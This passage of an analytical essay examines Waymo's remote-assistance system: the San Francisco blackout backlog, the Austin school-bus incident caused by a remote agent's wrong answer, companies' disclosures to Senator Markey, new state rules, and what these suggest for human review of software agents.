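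At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that first responders had to move, but declines to speculate about how the fleet affected their work.

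The two accounts are compatible. Three cars are a tiny share of 829, but a car in front of an ambulance does far more harm than one waiting on an empty street. An agent who took requests in order of arrival would have had no reason to help the car in front of the ambulance sooner.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith noticed from pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Answering a car's question doesn't help if the car in front is still waiting for its own answer. Staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which Smith points out is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Before Waymo had explained what happened, he also speculated that the company had a poor way of sorting requests when there were too many.

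Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so the company can respond sooner. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

Marking the area is probably the more useful change, because it replaces many urgent questions with one decision for the whole fleet. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was still adapting them to its larger fleet. Both changes are specific to power cuts and would help less after an earthquake that filled the streets with rubble, when every car might need a different answer.

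### The school bus in Austin

Waymo's cars had already been passing stopped school buses because of a software fault. In the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release from August 2025. A car would stop for a bus, then drive on because the software wrongly classified the car as being in the bus's way. Police issued 12 citations before Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November.

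NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the mistake on 12 January 2026, which involved a person. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

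The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and none crashed.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' letters, cites this event as a reason to doubt that cars will ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is fair, but cars are better at rejecting some kinds of advice than others.

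When an agent suggests a path, the car can check it against what its sensors detect and refuse if, for example, a cyclist is in the way. In Austin, the car asked the agent whether the signals were active because it couldn't tell by itself. The active signals were the only thing that made it illegal to proceed, and the lane ahead was presumably clear, so once the car accepted the agent's wrong answer, it had no reason to stay.

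The car could still have treated the answer as evidence rather than as a final ruling. Suppose it had put the chance of active signals at 70 percent, and agents answer this question wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%

If passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are active is below about 0.1 percent. A "No" from another agent would bring the chance just under that level, unless both agents had misjudged the same unclear video. Waiting for the bus to leave would have been safer, and because the car was empty, the delay would have mattered very little.

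Nobody has yet explained why the agent answered "No". The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active. Separate questions would have shown which one the agent got wrong. The agent may also have felt pressure to answer quickly, since Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness.

Markey's office raises two other possibilities, a slow connection and an agent without a US driver's licence, but neither seems likely. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a slightly delayed picture should also have shown them. The agent was in Michigan, and the licensing concern applies to Waymo's staff abroad.

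Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Investigators are also looking at another Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

On 9 November, NHTSA began a separate inquiry into whether the 2025 software update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Schools have recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, though police don't cite every violation. The inquiry should also help establish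 how many of the later incidents followed a wrong answer from remote staff.

### What the companies disclosed

Markey asked each company how often its vehicles use remote assistance and how often the human input changes the vehicle's plan. All seven refused to say. They were more willing to describe what their staff are allowed to do, and most gave a figure for transmission time.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way transmission time |
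|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a choice | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a plan | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, or drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | At worst 333 ms |

Markey's office considers the variation in these times a serious safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. During the blackout, cars waited for minutes because of the queue. The longest waits for an answer would therefore be more useful to know than transmission times, but Waymo gave only an average of "seconds".

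The companies gave several reasons for withholding how often their cars ask for advice. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that people would learn little from it, since its cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. May Mobility warned that the companies' figures weren't comparable and could mislead people.

Waymo is right that a request isn't the same as an intervention. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would exclude the requests Waymo considers unimportant.

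Motional came closest to providing useful data. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent now. That suggests its cars have become much better at getting around obstacles by themselves. The percentages don't show how often the cars still need help, because the total number of remote interactions could have risen or fallen.

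Nobody outside Waymo can work out how reliable its agents are without knowing how many answers they give. If agents gave one answer per trip and were wrong once in 10,000 answers, they would give 40 wrong answers a week at 400,000 trips a week. The wrong answer in Austin might be one of very few or one of many.

### New rules and a growing fleet

California adopted new rules in April 2026 that cover remote assistants as well as remote drivers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists requirements for training and qualifications. Emergency officials can also order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The city therefore doesn't have to persuade the company to act, although cars stuck in traffic may be unable to leave.

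Since 1 July, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold, but it doesn't apply to the cars' requests for advice from remote staff.

California requires remote assistants for robotaxis to hold a valid driver's licence but accepts foreign ones, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo can therefore keep using its staff in the Philippines, despite Senator Markey's objection that they may not know American road rules.

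Companies must now report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, but only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. At most about 63 of the 1,593 stops during the blackout would qualify. The new data will therefore leave out the failures most relevant to remote assistance, in which a car blocks a lane until an agent answers.

Other rules deal with emergencies. Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that the state will fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes Texas's new requirements for licences and emergency response plans.

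Waymo's fleet is growing. The Next Web (2026) reported that a May recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and an October headline in Claims Journal mentioned reports of a plan for 20,000. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 465 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car because its cars ask for less help per mile as the software improves. That makes sense for an ordinary day, but it would leave fewer people per car when a whole city has a problem at once.

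### What carries over to software agents

The question in Austin, whether a bus's lights were flashing, was a matter of perception, which cars normally handle in a fraction of a second. The agent received it because the software was uncertain, and the yes-or-no format left little room for judgment. The usual argument for a slow upper layer therefore doesn't fit this question very well. A person in that layer is much better suited to deciding whether a district has lost power or whether the fleet should leave the streets.

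The blackout also shows how a company can divide control in a way that leaves nobody with enough of it. Agents could answer only one car at a time, the waiting cars couldn't move without an answer, and dispatchers who knew about a blocked ambulance had to telephone the company. Waymo's managers could suspend the whole service, but didn't until nearly an hour after the surge began. An office that gives each reviewer one claim at a time could have the same problem if nobody watches for patterns across claims.

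Other parts of the robotaxi case apply less well to software agents. A robotaxi can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but the expense agent has no comparable way to check a reviewer's statement that a dinner was with a client. Letting the agent reject the reviewer's answers would therefore protect the company even less.

Requests also arrive at a different pace. A car reaches one intersection at a time, so a company can estimate how many requests it will get from the miles it expects its cars to drive. A software agent can open 1,000 files in a minute and produce a question about each one. But unlike a stopped car, a pending expense claim can't block an ambulance, so the company can let claims queue overnight if none is urgent.

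Mistakes on the road are also easier for outsiders to discover. The school bus in Austin had its own cameras, which recorded the Waymo car stopping and then driving past. If the reviewer wrongly approves a dinner, the only records may be the receipt and her answer, and both will make the claim look fine.
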